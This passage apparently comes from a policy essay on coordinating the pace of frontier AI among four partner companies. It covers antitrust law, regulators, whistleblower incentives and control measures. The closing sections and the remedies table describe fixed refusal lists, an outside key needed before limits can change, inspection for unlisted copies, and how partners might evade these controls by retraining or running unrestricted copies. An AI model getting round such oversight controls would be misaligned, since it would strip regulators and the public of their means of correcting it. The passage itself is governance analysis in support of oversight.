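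Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules, according to Fladgate. He feared that coordination would protect the few companies already ahead. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a cartel in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but disputed who should write them. BetaKit reported that Cohere later signed the Paris declaration on AI safety alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, which is consistent with his view.

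Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disputed the need for coordination, arguing that each laboratory already has strong incentives to move at a safe pace. That is partly true, since a company pays for an accident that customers can trace to it. That incentive is weaker in the overcharging example, because the harm is spread thinly and probably never discovered. A catastrophe could also cost far more than any company owns.

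The laboratories reply that competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage. Altman said the industry should be able to coordinate so that it has enough time to work safely, according to CNA. Amodei called regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective way to control the pace, because it would also bind unwilling developers. But a law can also favour large companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic of lobbying for a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, which puts leading models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times higher. A threshold that low would cover many smaller developers. Sacks opposes such laws, and his account of the lobbying needs confirmation, but anyone can check the arithmetic once a bill is public.

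### What the law allows a joint venture to do

The four partners don't need Amodei's waiver to decide how fast to develop their shared system. American courts generally treat a genuine joint venture's decisions about its own product more leniently than agreements about the partners' separate products. In *Texaco v. Dagher* (2006), the Supreme Court held that it was not automatically illegal for an oil venture to set one price for the two brands it sold. In *American Needle v. NFL* (2010), it held that football teams that license their separately owned logos together are still capable of conspiring, even if they call the arrangement a joint venture.

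So A, B, C and D are probably allowed to set the price of the payment tool. They face much greater legal risk if they also agree on what B charges for an assistant it built alone, or promise not to build rival systems. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh a research or production venture's benefits against its harm to competition. If the partners notify the government in time, the Act also limits private claims to actual damages rather than triple damages, but it doesn't make an unlawful agreement lawful.

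European law prohibits agreements that restrict competition unless they improve products or promote progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary, and leave real competition in place. Research ventures between competitors get a ready-made exemption if the partners' combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25 per cent. They lose it if the agreement stops a partner from doing its own research in the same field after the joint work ends. If D leaves, a broad ban on competing AI research could therefore lose the venture its exemption, while a temporary ban on training with the system's saved answers is easier to defend. A venture that operates as an independent business may also need approval as a merger.

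To help the partners follow these rules, the secretariat can collect sensitive facts from each partner and pass on only what the standing committee needs. The committee needs D's test results, for example, but not D's list of customers or its plans for a product outside the venture. A competition lawyer should attend when the agenda touches on the partners' own products, and the minutes should record the discussion. Small competitors should be able to use any published safety standard without joining the venture.

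### Remedies and how partners could weaken them

| Remedy | What outsiders gain | How the partners could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside seats on the committee | A voice before decisions, and access to the papers | Choosing friendly members, or settling matters before the meeting |
| Public reports | Evidence that people can compare from year to year | Calling awkward facts trade secrets |
| Regulator access | Someone who can demand original records | Hiring the regulator's experts, or lobbying to cut its budget |
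| Whistleblower protection | Warnings that no partner has approved | Telling fewer people |
| Limits on what the system does for its owners | Refusals that hold when all four partners agree | Retraining the system, or using an unrestricted copy |

The specimen mandate already gives the committee two independent members, but the partners appoint them. A regulator or an elected body of customers could choose one instead. That member could be useful even if outvoted every time, provided they can publish a dissent. The secretariat should also publish its own account of accidents and refusals each year, and list the subject of anything the partners made it leave out.

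A regulator can do more if it has staff and independence. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the American centre that tests frontier models has an allocation of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and by November 2026 it had stopped publishing its research. Its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The companies that signed the White House accord on superintelligence aim to hire an outside auditor by the end of December and have a board committee review compliance by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company would choose and pay its own auditor, which raises Tirole's problem again.

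Britain's AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers developers expertise and says the institute isn't trying to impose requirements. Australia plans to go further, and Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes a proposed regulator that could enforce independent evaluation and rapid incident reporting, with significant penalties. The Australian government hasn't yet published a bill or defined which companies it would cover. One regulator could lead oversight of a venture that sells in many countries, as the National Bank of Belgium does for Swift, but with legal power to demand records and impose fines.

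Whistleblowers can reveal what a regulator doesn't know to ask for. Suppose ten people know about the overcharging, and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 18 per cent, and the partners save money by keeping quiet. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 5 per cent, the chance of at least one report rises to 40 per cent, and owning up costs the partners less than keeping quiet. But if AI does most of the work and only two people know, the chance of a report is below 10 per cent even with protection. Davidson and colleagues describe a larger version of this danger, in which automation removes people who might have objected.

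California's frontier AI law of 2025 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. The consortium's agreement should extend similar protection to contractors, the secretariat and staff with other jobs, and let them go directly to a regulator. Competition authorities also encourage reporting by sparing the first company that confesses, as the Commission did with Daimler. In the overcharging example, D expects to lose 1.2 units by keeping quiet. If a regulator spared D everything except its 2-unit share of the ordinary cost of owning up, a reward of more than 0.8 units would make reporting worthwhile. The other partners would know this, and would have to consider that D might report them, as well as their employees.

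As automation leaves fewer people to witness misconduct, limits on the system become more important. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, whoever gives the order, and apply the same rule to internal use. The four partners could publish a short list of things the system won't do even if the committee is unanimous. The list might include deceiving a regulator, altering the secretariat's logs, secretly favouring one partner and helping anyone seize a government. A longer list would cause more mistaken refusals and give the partners a reason to drop the list.

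The partners could still vote to change the list, so an outside body should hold an extra key that the machines require before running a version with different limits. Ordinary releases shouldn't need its consent, because the body could then delay products for political reasons. It also needs its own way to see every running copy, and the right to inspect sites where the partners might be running unlisted copies.
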